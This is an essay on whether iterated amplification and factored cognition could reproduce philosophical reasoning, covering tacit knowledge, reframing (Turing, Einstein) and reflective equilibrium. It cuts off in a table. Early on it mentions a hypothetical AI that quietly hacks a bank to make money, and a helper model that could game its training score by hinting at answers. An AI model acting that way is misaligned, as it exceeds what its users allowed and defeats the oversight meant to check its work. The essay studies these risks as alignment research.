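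Dai raised this because he suspected that helpfulness also depends on tacit knowledge. To break down a request helpfully, a worker has to understand what the user means, what the user would object to, and how to keep the user in control. Workers who see only fragments might take requests too literally without noticing. A system told to make money might quietly hack into a bank because it did not realise that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano classed that as a failure of competence, and thought a system could avoid such an obvious one. He wanted a system that tries to do what the user wants and can discuss its own limits sensibly. He accepted that moral progress might then lag behind other kinds of progress because nobody can automate it. That is a large concession about philosophy, but his case for safety still holds if the system does recognise its limits.

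Two years later, in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano himself described a case that he could not decompose. He imagined a model that has read a great deal of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but no translations between them. Two AI systems then debate in front of a human judge whether *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". The debaters could cite passages that use the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it they must agree on what the rest of the passage means.

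An example with invented numbers shows why such knowledge is hard to divide. Suppose each use of *qapla* is 5 per cent more likely if the word means "great success" than if it means something else. After 200 independent uses, the odds in favour of that meaning have grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A reader who has absorbed all 200 is rightly confident, but can't point to any one passage that proves it. A worker who sees only one passage will probably report that it makes no difference, and combining 200 such reports loses the evidence. A philosopher might have learned much of what they know about words like "knowledge" and "blame" in this way.

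Christiano tentatively suggested training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, who would use the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text. Better guesses would indicate better explanations. However, a commenter pointed out that the helper could earn the same score by hinting at the next word. Christiano called the idea a vague hope and the problem a core open question, which is closer to Dai's position than his own earlier answer was.

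### Overseers who see little and overseers who see much

Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two versions of the scheme by how much each worker may read. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day and can look at as much of the task as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a finite list and forwards everything else unread. Christiano's limits on safe input allow a few dozen words at most, or between 6 and 24 pixels of a greyscale image with 16 shades, which is too little to recognise a friend's face.

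High-bandwidth overseers keep much of their tacit knowledge. Saunders expects them to bring common sense about people's motives, and he thinks a competent one might make good decisions without an explicit theory of how to decide. They are also easier to corrupt. Low-bandwidth oversight reduces that risk, but Saunders says it requires humans to work out how to reason explicitly. The AI then learns from that explicit reasoning instead of learning how to reason from the humans themselves.

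He warns against combining the attractions of the two versions. Someone might find amplification plausible because they picture sensible people with a day each, and then become more confident because Christiano believes it can work, although his belief mainly concerns the low-bandwidth version. The same mistake is possible in philosophy. A good philosopher may be able to sense that something is wrong with a paper on free will after a day with it, but this is little evidence of what they could do with one sentence from it.

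Christiano argues that explicit reasoning can recover more than one might think. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image the judge cannot see. One debater says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. When challenged, that debater says that two lines meet at an angle of about 60 degrees. The debate continues this way until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may inspect. Christiano thinks the honest debater can win quite easily.

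Recognising a cat is about as tacit as a skill can be, so the game does count against the tacit-knowledge premise. People who cannot say how they reached a judgement may still be able to defend it in another way. In the game, that defence ends with pixels whose shade nobody disputes. But two philosophers arguing about the woman and the stopped clock can agree about every fact in the story (her belief, the clock's good record, the coincidence) and still disagree about whether she knows the time.

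Designers can also prepare workers beforehand because, as Saunders pointed out to Dai, the limits apply only while a worker is answering. They could spend as long as they liked training people, writing a manual and testing them with trick questions. The manual would contain only what its writers could put into words. Training can also develop tacit skill, as Tanaka's apprenticeship did, but skill in responding to whole arguments is of little use to someone who sees only fragments.

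### Ramanujan's street

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered a harder case in a 2020 podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. His example was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could answer difficult problems at once but say little about how he did it. In the best-known story, a friend read him a magazine puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Which house is it? Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had seen that the answer must be a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

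If the house is number x and the last house is number n, the two totals are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

The fraction (2n + 1)/2x must therefore be very close to √2. Cutting off the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) at successive points gives the best approximations to √2, such as 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the permitted range.

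Bounded workers could find that answer too. There are 451 possible lengths for the street, and one worker could test each by checking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Another could confirm that the house numbers on each side of 204 add up to 20,706. This search would not produce the continued fraction, which gives the solutions for streets of any length. But once someone suggests the continued fraction, the derivation takes a few lines that strangers can check. Ramanujan's tacit skill therefore mattered for finding the solution, but hardly any of it is needed to verify it.

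Shah suggested that a very large tree might make up for such a skill by trying many possibilities, or by discovering rules of thumb and trusting them because they work in practice. Buck Shlegeris, his fellow guest, objected that search alone is not enough. Distillation has to compress the tree's work into a model that runs quickly, which is possible only if the problem can be solved quickly and the tree was solving it inefficiently. Shah replied that a quick method must exist because Ramanujan was fast, but he agreed that nobody knows whether distillation would find it. Shlegeris put the chance that factored cognition basically works at 30 to 50 per cent, while Shah could imagine arriving at anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

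### Primitives

In *Intuition*, part of a series on factored cognition, Rafael Harth takes up Shah's example and disputes the idea that intuition is a special way of thinking. People catch balls without being aware of the calculation involved, and the answer to a simple multiplication just appears, but they do not usually call either of these intuition. A mathematician who feels sure of a conjecture may call it intuition at first, but stops after finding a proof, even though the proof did not produce the feeling. Harth concludes that people say "intuition" when they cannot explain a result afterwards. This fits his cases and somewhat helps defenders of amplification, because an expert's hunch can enter the tree as a suggestion and other workers can look for the explanation. It helps them most in mathematics, where a proof can settle whether the hunch is right.

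Harth next argues that all thinking resembles intuition, because the brain delivers results and hides nearly all the steps. He calls a computation that the brain performs without conscious involvement a primitive. Someone who has no primitive for a large multiplication has to build the answer from smaller primitives. This is hard to dispute as a description of what people notice about their own thinking, but it does not yet count against amplification, which already allows for undivided judgements. Many primitives are also harmless because a worker can confirm their results by other means, such as adding up five eights to check that 8 × 5 is 40.

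The threat comes from Harth's account of how primitives grow out of talent and long experience, such as seeing thousands of chess positions until some simply look promising. He mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, though he doubts it is literally true. That would be 40,000 shifts of 15 minutes, but 40,000 people who have each worked one shift do not together have a master's skill. Shah gives a similar example in the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. People who have never studied differential geometry must solve the last problem in a textbook on it, but each has only ten minutes, which is too short to read the book. A student who has worked through the earlier exercises sees things in the problem that a newcomer does not.

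Harth infers that designers should start with an expert, and that the tree can use the expert's primitives but cannot add many more. He allows for some growth, since all learning probably creates primitives. His inference is less secure than his account of experience, because a tree can replace a missing primitive with an explicit procedure, as it did for the street with 288 houses. Distillation also gives the trained model new single-step abilities, which the workers in the next round can use. These abilities reproduce answers that some larger tree could have reached, so they make the system faster but don't let it do anything such trees could not. Harth's conclusion therefore holds only if some primitives have no explicit substitute of any size. Philosophy is a plausible place to find them, because a long philosophical search often has no test for success.

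### A hidden state that changes with the argument

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) says more about what philosophers do with their experience. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments, they evaluate the ones they have, and they update a hidden state that changes how they do both. One way to write this is with s for the state, a for an argument and v for the verdict on it:

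- proposing: a is drawn from P(a | s)
- evaluating: v = E(a, s)
- updating: s′ = U(s, a, v)

The stopped-clock story shows why the updating matters. A philosopher who hears it for the first time changes their mind about one definition of knowledge. They also start checking every other definition for ways a belief could be true by luck, and inventing similar stories. Nobody has to tell them to, and they may not notice they are doing it.

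A worker who forgets everything after each task starts every task in the same state. Other workers can send a record of earlier arguments and verdicts, but the record doesn't contain the state the first philosopher was in after working through them. To reach that state, the new worker would have to read the record and respond to it as the first philosopher did, which takes time and a larger message.

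Dai is more concerned with whether a machine could learn the whole process from written philosophy. He sees no reason to be confident that the tempting plan of training a model only to evaluate arguments, then searching for those it rates most highly, would avoid disaster in the long run, since it leaves out proposing and updating. The plan also depends on whether anyone can train a reliable evaluator of philosophy. Proposing is hard to learn because there are few examples, as philosophers publish a small fraction of the ideas they consider and important new ones are rare. Updating is hard to learn because the state being updated is never written down. A book on free will contains its author's final arguments, but little about how reading an opponent ten years earlier changed which questions the author thought worth asking.

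Dai's view that machine learning may be unable to capture these two activities at all seems too strong, because models often infer things that nobody recorded. A model can better predict the next page of a philosopher's book if it infers what the philosopher has come to believe, and letters, drafts and replies to critics provide further evidence. But different hidden states can fit the same record and lead to different conclusions on a question nobody has asked yet. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its output indefinitely and succeeds if it eventually stops on the right answer. An observer who sees only the output so far cannot tell whether an imitation will stop on the same answer.

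A commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with one another and with human reasoning held back from training. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could begin to trust them. Dai answered that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody yet knows to test. Agreement would still be some evidence, but it is weakest for new kinds of questions, where people most need help.

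### Workers who arrive already expert

All these arguments assume that workers must acquire their tacit skill inside the tree or receive it in messages. The main reply is that workers can have it from the start. Language models learned to translate by training on huge collections of mostly English text, although nobody trained them specifically for translation. If such a model is the worker, it can translate a sentence well in a few seconds. It is already skilled, even though it works briefly and forgets everything afterwards. A distilled model can also start with its skill.

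This reply defeats part of the objection. Harth's 10,000 hours are no obstacle if the worker got the equivalent in training. Experts can also convey more to each other in short messages. Two philosophers with the same education can settle in a sentence what would take a newcomer a month, because each can rely on the other to supply the missing background. If every worker has read all of published philosophy, a message needs to contain only what is new.

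Workers with prior training still need to see the whole task. Even a model that translates very well will write *sa voiture et sa voiture* for "his car and her car" if it receives the two halves separately, so the designers would have to choose high-bandwidth oversight and accept its risks. Workers will also lose what they learn during the inquiry unless the designers retrain them along the way or give them a memory.

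Amplification was supposed to produce answers that people could trust because humans had chosen the steps and could inspect them. The larger concession is that if the workers' skill comes from training on a large body of text, nobody assembled that skill from inspected steps. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the internal workings of AI models, said that how a trained model performs its tasks is a mystery his field is trying to solve. Researchers can observe the parts of a model much more easily than those of a living brain, so models may become easier to understand. Until they do, Dai has a strong objection when he asks Christiano what the tree adds if the important abilities come from ordinary machine learning.

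One answer is that human experts are opaque too, and people trust them within limits. Workers can also cross-examine one another. They might ask the same model about the woman and the clock, then about a man with a stuck thermometer, and look for inconsistent verdicts. This would expose erratic judgement but not a bias that affects every verdict equally, and copies of one model are likely to share their biases. Copies of one person would share theirs too, but the scheme began with a person whose judgement its designers had decided to trust. A model that learned philosophy from books might have picked up good judgement or merely the habits of the profession, and the two would look much the same on familiar questions.

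Christiano discusses a model that reports an intuition that some business plan will make a lot of money. The user can follow the advice without understanding it, or ignore it and risk falling behind competitors. Either way, the user will eventually learn from the profits whether the intuition was sound. No such test exists for a model's intuition about which beings deserve moral concern. The developers would need some other reason to trust the model's philosophical judgement before using it as a worker, and amplification was supposed to provide that reason.

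## Insights that change the question being asked

A worker with excellent judgement still answers whatever question someone sends, and the reframing premise concerns cases where the question itself is at fault. For example, a farmer wants to put 27 animals in four pens so that every pen holds an odd number. The natural first step is to look for four odd numbers that add up to 27, but none exist because four odd numbers always have an even sum. The puzzle becomes easy once the farmer allows one pen to surround others. The farmer can put nine animals in each of three pens and build the fourth pen around all three, so that it holds 27.

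Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave this puzzle to students. Another of their problems asks for exactly 77 ounces of water, using containers that hold 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. A team could easily divide up the possible combinations, and someone would eventually find that filling the 11-ounce container seven times and emptying it into the 163-ounce one gives the right amount. This is a hard subproblem, but the question stays the same throughout. Reframing replaces the question, or the concepts in it, so that answers the thinker had excluded become available.

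Suppose the worker at the top of a tree turns the animal puzzle into "Which four odd numbers add up to 27?" and divides the possible combinations among the workers below. Each of them correctly reports that their combinations fail. The top worker made the mistake before writing any subquestions, by assuming that no animal can be in two pens at once. The workers below see only numbers, so checking their answers could not reveal the mistake. Each subquestion is chosen to help answer the one above it, so an assumption built into the first question affects the whole tree.

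The worker at the top does receive all those reports of failure, and will suspect the equation if they know that the puzzle has a solution. But nobody knows in advance that a philosophical question has an answer, so repeated failure might mean that the question is confused, or only that it is hard.

### Turing and the clerk

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed what they called the main problem of mathematical logic, which was to find a mechanical method for deciding whether any formula of a certain logical system is provable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), they expected such a method to exist. Logicians already had methods for two simpler parts of the system. A tree of workers might have continued this way, with each worker taking one fragment of logic, and many of them could have succeeded without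 bringing anyone closer to a general method.

There isn't one, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936. To prove this they had to say what every possible method would be like, and until then "mechanical" had only an informal meaning. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wrote that the real question was "What are the possible processes which can be carried out in computing a number?" He answered it by describing a clerk doing sums. (A "computer" was then a person.)

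1. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper. A single strip of squares is enough.
2. There are finitely many kinds of symbol. With infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
3. The clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same.
4. The clerk has finitely many states of mind, for much the same reason.
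5. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine the next step. The clerk changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may enter a new state of mind.

Turing argued that a simple machine can carry out any calculation a person can do by following fixed rules. He proved that no such machine can tell, for every machine of this kind, whether it will ever print a 0. He also showed how to write a formula for each machine that is provable exactly when the machine does print one. Hilbert's problem asked for a method to decide whether any given formula is provable. If there were such a method, a machine could use it to tell which machines ever print a 0, which Turing had proved impossible.

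Much of this work is easy to divide among workers. One could consider whether the clerk needs two-dimensional paper, and another whether infinitely many symbols would matter. The proof about machines and the translation into formulas are separate tasks. Even part of the reframing is routine. Anyone who has failed to find something can ask whether it exists, and Hilbert accepted a proof of impossibility as a way to settle a problem. A worker with a standing instruction to define terms might then ask what a method is.

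Those moves would take someone about as far as Church got. He published the same negative result a few months before Turing, and defined a method in terms of functions that a person can calculate by repeated substitution. The logician Kurt Gödel thought this definition "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted Church's claim only after seeing Turing's analysis. The two definitions cover exactly the same functions, but Turing also made it obvious that his matched what people meant by "mechanical". He needed a definition that was exact enough for a proof, wide enough to cover everything a clerk might do, and recognisable as a description of a clerk's work. Someone with only the first two requirements might have stopped where Church did.

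The finished idea, set out in the five steps above, takes a couple of minutes to read, and a worker with a quarter of an hour could examine it. But the examination is not formal. Turing says that any argument for his definition must in the end appeal to intuition. *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis* (Israel, 2002) discusses how Gödel and the logician Robin Gandy each raised the possibility of procedures that do not reduce to Turing's basic steps.

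Turing also imagined a clerk who does one step at a sitting, leaves a note explaining how to go on, and then forgets everything. Like the careful clerk who counts as a universal reasoner, this clerk is a bounded worker who keeps his memory on paper. But someone has to write the first note, and the clerk could follow notes forever without asking what computing is.

### Einstein and Lorentz's local time

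Albert Einstein worked for at least seven years on the problems that led to special relativity. His breakthrough, which he later called "The Step", was to recognise that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events happen at the same time. Norton reports in *Discovering the Relativity of Simultaneity* that Einstein then needed only five or six weeks to finish his 1905 paper.

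Three claims had been in conflict:

- The laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion.
- The speed of light does not depend on the speed of its source.
- Velocities add in the ordinary way, so someone who chases a light beam should find it moving more slowly.

Any two of these claims are compatible, but all three together are not: the laws of physics are the same for all uniformly moving observers, the speed of light does not depend on the speed of its source, and velocities add in the ordinary way. A theory of light as particles that pick up the speed of their source satisfies the first and third, a theory of waves in an ether satisfies the second and third, and special relativity satisfies the first two. A tree of separately checked steps would therefore have to compare conclusions three at a time to find the conflict. Einstein recalled in a 1922 lecture that he knew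 the constant speed of light was inconsistent with the ordinary addition of velocities, and spent almost a year trying fruitlessly to resolve this. The ordinary addition of velocities depends on the assumption that everybody must agree about whether two distant events are simultaneous, and a search for conflicts among stated conclusions would miss that assumption if nobody had stated it.

The argument against that assumption is simple. Two clocks, A and B, stand at opposite ends of a platform, and each flashes when it reads zero. An observer midway between them sees both flashes at the same moment and concludes that the clocks agree. A second observer sees the platform moving from A towards B. For this observer, the midpoint moves away from where A flashed and towards where B flashed, so the light from A has farther to go. Both flashes travel at the same speed and still reach the midpoint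 together, so the second observer concludes that A flashed first, and both observers are correct.

If the clocks are a distance D apart and the platform moves at a speed v much lower than the speed of light c, the disagreement is about vD/c². For clocks 600,000 kilometres apart and a platform moving at 30 kilometres per second, roughly the earth's speed around the sun, the disagreement is 0.0002 seconds.

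The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had published the same formula in 1895. He called t′ = t − vx/c² "local time", where x is position along the direction of motion, and used it to turn known solutions of the equations of electromagnetism into new ones. He regarded it as a mathematical device. Einstein wrote in 1907 that one needed only to realise that Lorentz's quantity could be defined as time itself. A worker who had to explain local time in 1895 would have said that it made calculations easier, which was correct by the standards of the theory.

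Norton conjectures that Einstein discovered the relativity of simultaneity by thinking about stellar aberration, a small shift in the apparent position of stars. Lorentz treated a moving earth under a resting star as physically different from a moving star above a resting earth, and used local time to show that the shift would be the same in both cases. Einstein did not believe in absolute rest, so for him these were two descriptions of one situation, and the change in timing between them had to be a fact about time. On this account, he needed to consider the principle of relativity, the astronomical result and Lorentz's formula for local time together, though separate workers could have supplied each of them.

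Nobody knows whether Einstein found special relativity this way, and Norton points out that there is no direct evidence for the usual story about clocks either. Einstein also acknowledged a debt to the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach. Norton (2004), in *How Hume and Mach Helped Einstein Find Special Relativity*, argues that the decisive help was a general account of concepts rather than any doctrine about space and time. Someone dividing a problem in electrodynamics among workers would have had little reason to assign one of them to read Hume.

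Turing's and Einstein's reframings are famous successes, and there is no comparable record of reframings that wasted a decade. Turing could prove a theorem with his new concept, and physicists could test Einstein's theory. Philosophers who reframe a question about blame or knowledge can rarely do either.

### How sudden insight is

If a reframing arrives all at once, nobody could assign part of it to a worker. Psychologists have looked for this suddenness in people solving small puzzles. In their first experiment, Metcalfe and Wiebe gave 26 volunteers five puzzles that seemed to require insight and five multistep problems, such as the water-container problem. Every 15 seconds, the volunteers marked a line from cold to hot to show how close they felt to a solution. A second experiment, with 73 students, compared insight puzzles with school algebra. The first experiment produced usable warmth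 ratings from 19 people, and the second from 39.

Warmth tended to rise gradually during algebra problems and to change little during insight puzzles until the answer came. The difference was moderate. The correlation between the type of problem and the rise in warmth was 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

The students were also poor judges of which insight puzzles they would solve. Their advance rankings correlated with their results at 0.40 for algebra, but at only 0.08 for insight puzzles, which is indistinguishable from zero. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles and solved 34 per cent. A puzzle's success rate across the whole group predicted results much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Someone deciding which branches of a tree deserve more time should therefore not rely on the workers' sense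 of progress. A tree could keep records of how other workers had done, which would be more useful.

Metcalfe and Wiebe admit that they had no well-defined test for an insight problem. They propose defining such problems by the sudden jump in warmth, which would make the suddenness of insight true by definition. Later results are mixed. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* reports a more abrupt rise for riddles that people solved with an "Aha!" experience. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, showed people short films of magic tricks and found no difference in warmth between the solutions that viewers attributed to insight and the others.

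Other researchers try to observe the change in how people represent a problem. According to representational change theory, which *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* summarises, people get stuck because they group the parts of a problem unhelpfully or impose a constraint that the problem does not contain. People who get stuck on the animal puzzle, for example, assume that pens cannot overlap.

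Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, recorded the eye movements of 61 people as they tried to make a false matchstick equation true by moving one stick. People concentrated on the numerals, but the solution required changing the plus sign. After five minutes, 34 per cent had succeeded. The researchers then told the rest that they could change the operators too, but only a further 11 per cent of the participants found the answer. About five in six of those who received the hint still failed, although they had been told which assumption to drop.

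The solvers who needed no hint began to look much more at the plus sign in roughly the last tenth of their time. The team's earlier report had described a gradual shift, but Graf and colleagues now argue that a common statistical method can make a sudden change look gradual. They also discuss a 1994 experiment by Durso and colleagues, who asked people working on a word puzzle to rate how closely pairs of words were related. The ratings for the important pairs rose before anyone solved the puzzle, and Durso and colleagues compared insight to dynamite with "a long fuse".

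A feeling of insight is weak evidence that someone has changed the question they are asking. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, asked 377 students for their first idea on each of four puzzles, and later asked them to rate the strength of any "Aha!" experience. Ratings were highest when a student's first idea had been right, and lower when the student had started wrongly and changed approach, though some students may have changed their view of a puzzle before they wrote anything down. *Deconstructing Insight* reports that the more sudden a solution felt, the less restructuring people tended to think it had involved (a correlation of −0.39).

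An answer that seems to come from nowhere may therefore have developed gradually. Whether workers could share that gradual progress is less clear. The people in the word puzzle could rate pairs of words without knowing why their ratings were changing, and in principle a worker could send such ratings to someone else. But each insight developed in one person's mind, and the puzzles took only minutes. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Einstein's remark that he very rarely thought in words, which would make it hard to write down a partial insight for someone else to continue.

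### Frameworks that change as wholes

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made a similar claim about entire sciences. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, from revolutions, in which they replace that framework. The LitCharts study guide *intuition and emotion* quotes him as saying that the new framework "emerges all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night", in the mind of someone immersed in a crisis.

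Bounded workers are well suited to normal science, where the framework defines what counts as a puzzle and as a solution, but not to revolutions. Kuhn also held that theories from different periods are in some deep ways not comparable, a thesis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* calls controversial. If he was right, workers would have trouble even checking a new framework, because they would judge it by the standards of the old one.

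The main objection is that frameworks often change piece by piece. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists revise their theories, methods and aims at different times, and that the changes look simultaneous only from a distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* treats it as an open question whether all revolutions have the same structure. Einstein's case partly supports Laudan. Einstein abandoned the ether and absolute simultaneity but kept the equations of electromagnetism and used the same formula for time as Lorentz.

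Small changes are easier to hand to a worker and to check, but someone still has to choose what to change. Einstein, for example, changed the meaning of time because of everything else he wanted to keep.

### Philosophy as the search for ways to divide

The objection to amplification follows almost immediately from one account of philosophy. Thane Ruthenis's prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, published by the research group AI Impacts, defines philosophical reasoning as finding the assumptions that let people split a domain into parts and study each separately. Physics, chemistry, economics and psychology all grew out of philosophy in this way. A physicist can now ignore psychology because earlier thinkers worked out the boundary between the two fields.

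Ruthenis borrows a formal version from the researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the parts of a domain, and let H be a short list of higher-level facts about it. H is a good choice if

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other parts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H).

In other words, once someone knows H, the other parts tell them almost nothing more about Lᵢ. If the domain is a spinning gear, H might include its speed and material. Someone who knows these learns little about one patch of metal by examining another. Phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, was a bad choice of H because its supporters had to give it positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn.

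The formula also implies that workers who all know H lose nothing by working in isolation, because the worker on L₁ doesn't need to hear from the worker on L₂. But somebody must find H before dividing the work, and by Ruthenis's definition, finding H is the philosophical part. A scheme that starts from a decomposition therefore starts after the philosophy is done. Ruthenis similarly concludes that people cannot competently outsource philosophical projects in general, because they don't know how the subject divides.

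The definition describes how new sciences begin better than it describes philosophy as a whole. Gettier's counterexamples refuted an analysis of knowledge without dividing anything. Ruthenis extends the definition to ethics, but has to allow for decisions about which moral intuitions to count, and much of the dispute in ethics is about those decisions.

The conclusion about outsourcing is also stronger than the argument supports. Ruthenis thinks people find H partly by trying possible decompositions more or less at random and discarding those that fail, using many examples and some unknown rules of thumb. A designer could divide that search without knowing the right H, but would need candidates and a test. Workers could even share the testing by checking whether one example in a pair still helps to predict the other once H is known. This might work for gears or chemical reactions, but in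 a dispute about justice, people would first have to agree on what they were trying to predict.

### What workers could do about a bad question

A designer could tell every worker to ask whether a question is well posed before answering it. This would probably help with the animal puzzle, where someone who had to list the assumptions behind the equation might mention that the pens do not overlap. But most questions have no complete list of assumptions, and people leave out the ones that seem too obvious to doubt, as absolute simultaneity once did. A worker who sees only the question also doesn't see the long record of failure that would be the best reason to doubt it. The designer could send that record too, but this would make the messages longer, and the matchstick experiment suggests that many workers would remain stuck even with the right assumption in front of them.

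Trying many framings in parallel makes better use of a tree's size. Suppose a question rests on 20 listed assumptions. Each can be kept or dropped, which gives 1,048,576 combinations. The ten-level tree of 1.1 billion workers could spend about a thousand working days on each one, a more thorough search than people in any field have ever made of their own assumptions.

However, the search covers only the assumptions on the list, and dropping one leaves a gap that somebody has to fill. Denying that observers must agree about simultaneity is a useful start, but it leaves open how their times are related. A thousand days may also be too few. Ten years passed between Lorentz's formula and Einstein's paper, and a manager who closed unpromising branches early might have closed that one. Extending every branch takes much more work, and the workers' own sense of whether they are close is unreliable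 for this sort of problem.

The most hopeful reply is that a good framing may be much easier to recognise than to find. Both historical cases support this, since a careful outsider can follow Turing's clerk or Einstein's clocks in a few minutes. Psychology provides some support too. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) found that stronger feelings of insight went with more accurate solutions, and they count at least six studies with the same basic result. But those studies used puzzles with known answers, and people also have "Aha!" experiences about wrong solutions. Wiley and Miller's results suggest that the feeling partly reflects how easily an answer came.

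The people who recognised the historical reframings already knew the subject well, unlike an outsider given fifteen minutes. Gödel had spent years on the concepts that Turing clarified. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories shared a formula and predicted the same aberration, so a worker who compared the formula with that observation would have approved both. To choose between them, people had to ask what each theory required them to believe about everything else. The claim that judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce needs its own evidence, but judges also need to know what a framing is for. Someone who read Turing's description of the clerk without having heard of Hilbert's problem could confirm that clerks work like that, but would have no reason to think the description important.

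## Why philosophical arguments are hard to check one step at a time

If people could check a philosophical argument piece by piece, it would matter much less who had thought of it. Mathematicians can already check formal proofs this way. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, so a worker can confirm line 412 by looking only at the two lines it cites. If the workers approve every line, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if none of them knows what the theorem is.

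The inferences in a philosophical argument can be just as easy to check, as in the stopped-clock case. But someone who accepts an inference and rejects its conclusion has to give up one of the premises. Which premise they can reasonably give up depends on their other beliefs, which a worker who sees only that step doesn't know.

### Premises that depend on one another

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist who tests a hypothesis needs many other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, including some about the instruments. If the prediction is false, then the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the physicist cannot tell which by logic alone.

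In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were no more planets, and calculated where an unknown one would have to be. Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that place in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by predicting a planet close to the sun. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly by replacing Newton's theory. A worker who checked the calculation of either orbit would have found every line correct but not learned which assumption to drop.

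The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs, and that even the laws of logic are open to revision. He later took the more moderate view that a test concerns a sizeable cluster of beliefs, not everything a person believes. This view is more favorable to amplification because a worker with a day might be able to read a whole cluster, although somebody still has to know which beliefs are in it.

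The dominant method in moral and political philosophy assumes this dependence. John Rawls called the method reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person starts with the moral judgements they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain. They then look for principles that account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either one, and they continue until everything fits. Rawls wanted people to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, though he doubted that anyone could.

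Even the rules workers would use for local checks may depend on this kind of fit. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1955 that people justify an inference by showing that it conforms to a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it agrees with their judgements about particular inferences.

In a tree of subquestions, each answer depends only on the answers below it. If beliefs can support each other, as most readers of Rawls think, the tree records only part of what justifies a conclusion.

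Mutual support can also become circular without anyone noticing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. They then further argue for the principle on the grounds that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But their only reason for denying responsibility is the conviction they started with. A worker who saw only the further argument would count it as extra support. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed excluding such cases by requiring the background theories to rest on different judgements from the principle.

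Workers could partly enforce this constraint by each recording which beliefs an answer relied on, so that a simple program could find circular reasoning. The program could not find a common source that nobody had recorded, such as a dislike of inequality that makes both arguments attractive.

People who follow the method faithfully can also reach different conclusions, and Rawls accepted that the course of someone's reflection may affect where they end up. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of cases affected their judgements, even when the philosophers were experts on the topic. Isolated workers might do better here, because someone who sees only one case can't be influenced by an earlier one. But someone would still have to reconcile their verdicts, and the order in which that person considered them might affect the result.

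Critics sometimes complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to count as a method. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun respond with a formal model in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory meant to systematise them. Clerks could carry out such a model one step at a time, but they would not be deciding what the initial commitments should be or whether the model was a good account of justification.

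### From 100 people to 400

The philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition argument, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows how steps that are easy to accept can lead to a conclusion many people reject. It compares populations by the welfare of their members, on a scale where any level above zero means a life worth living.

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
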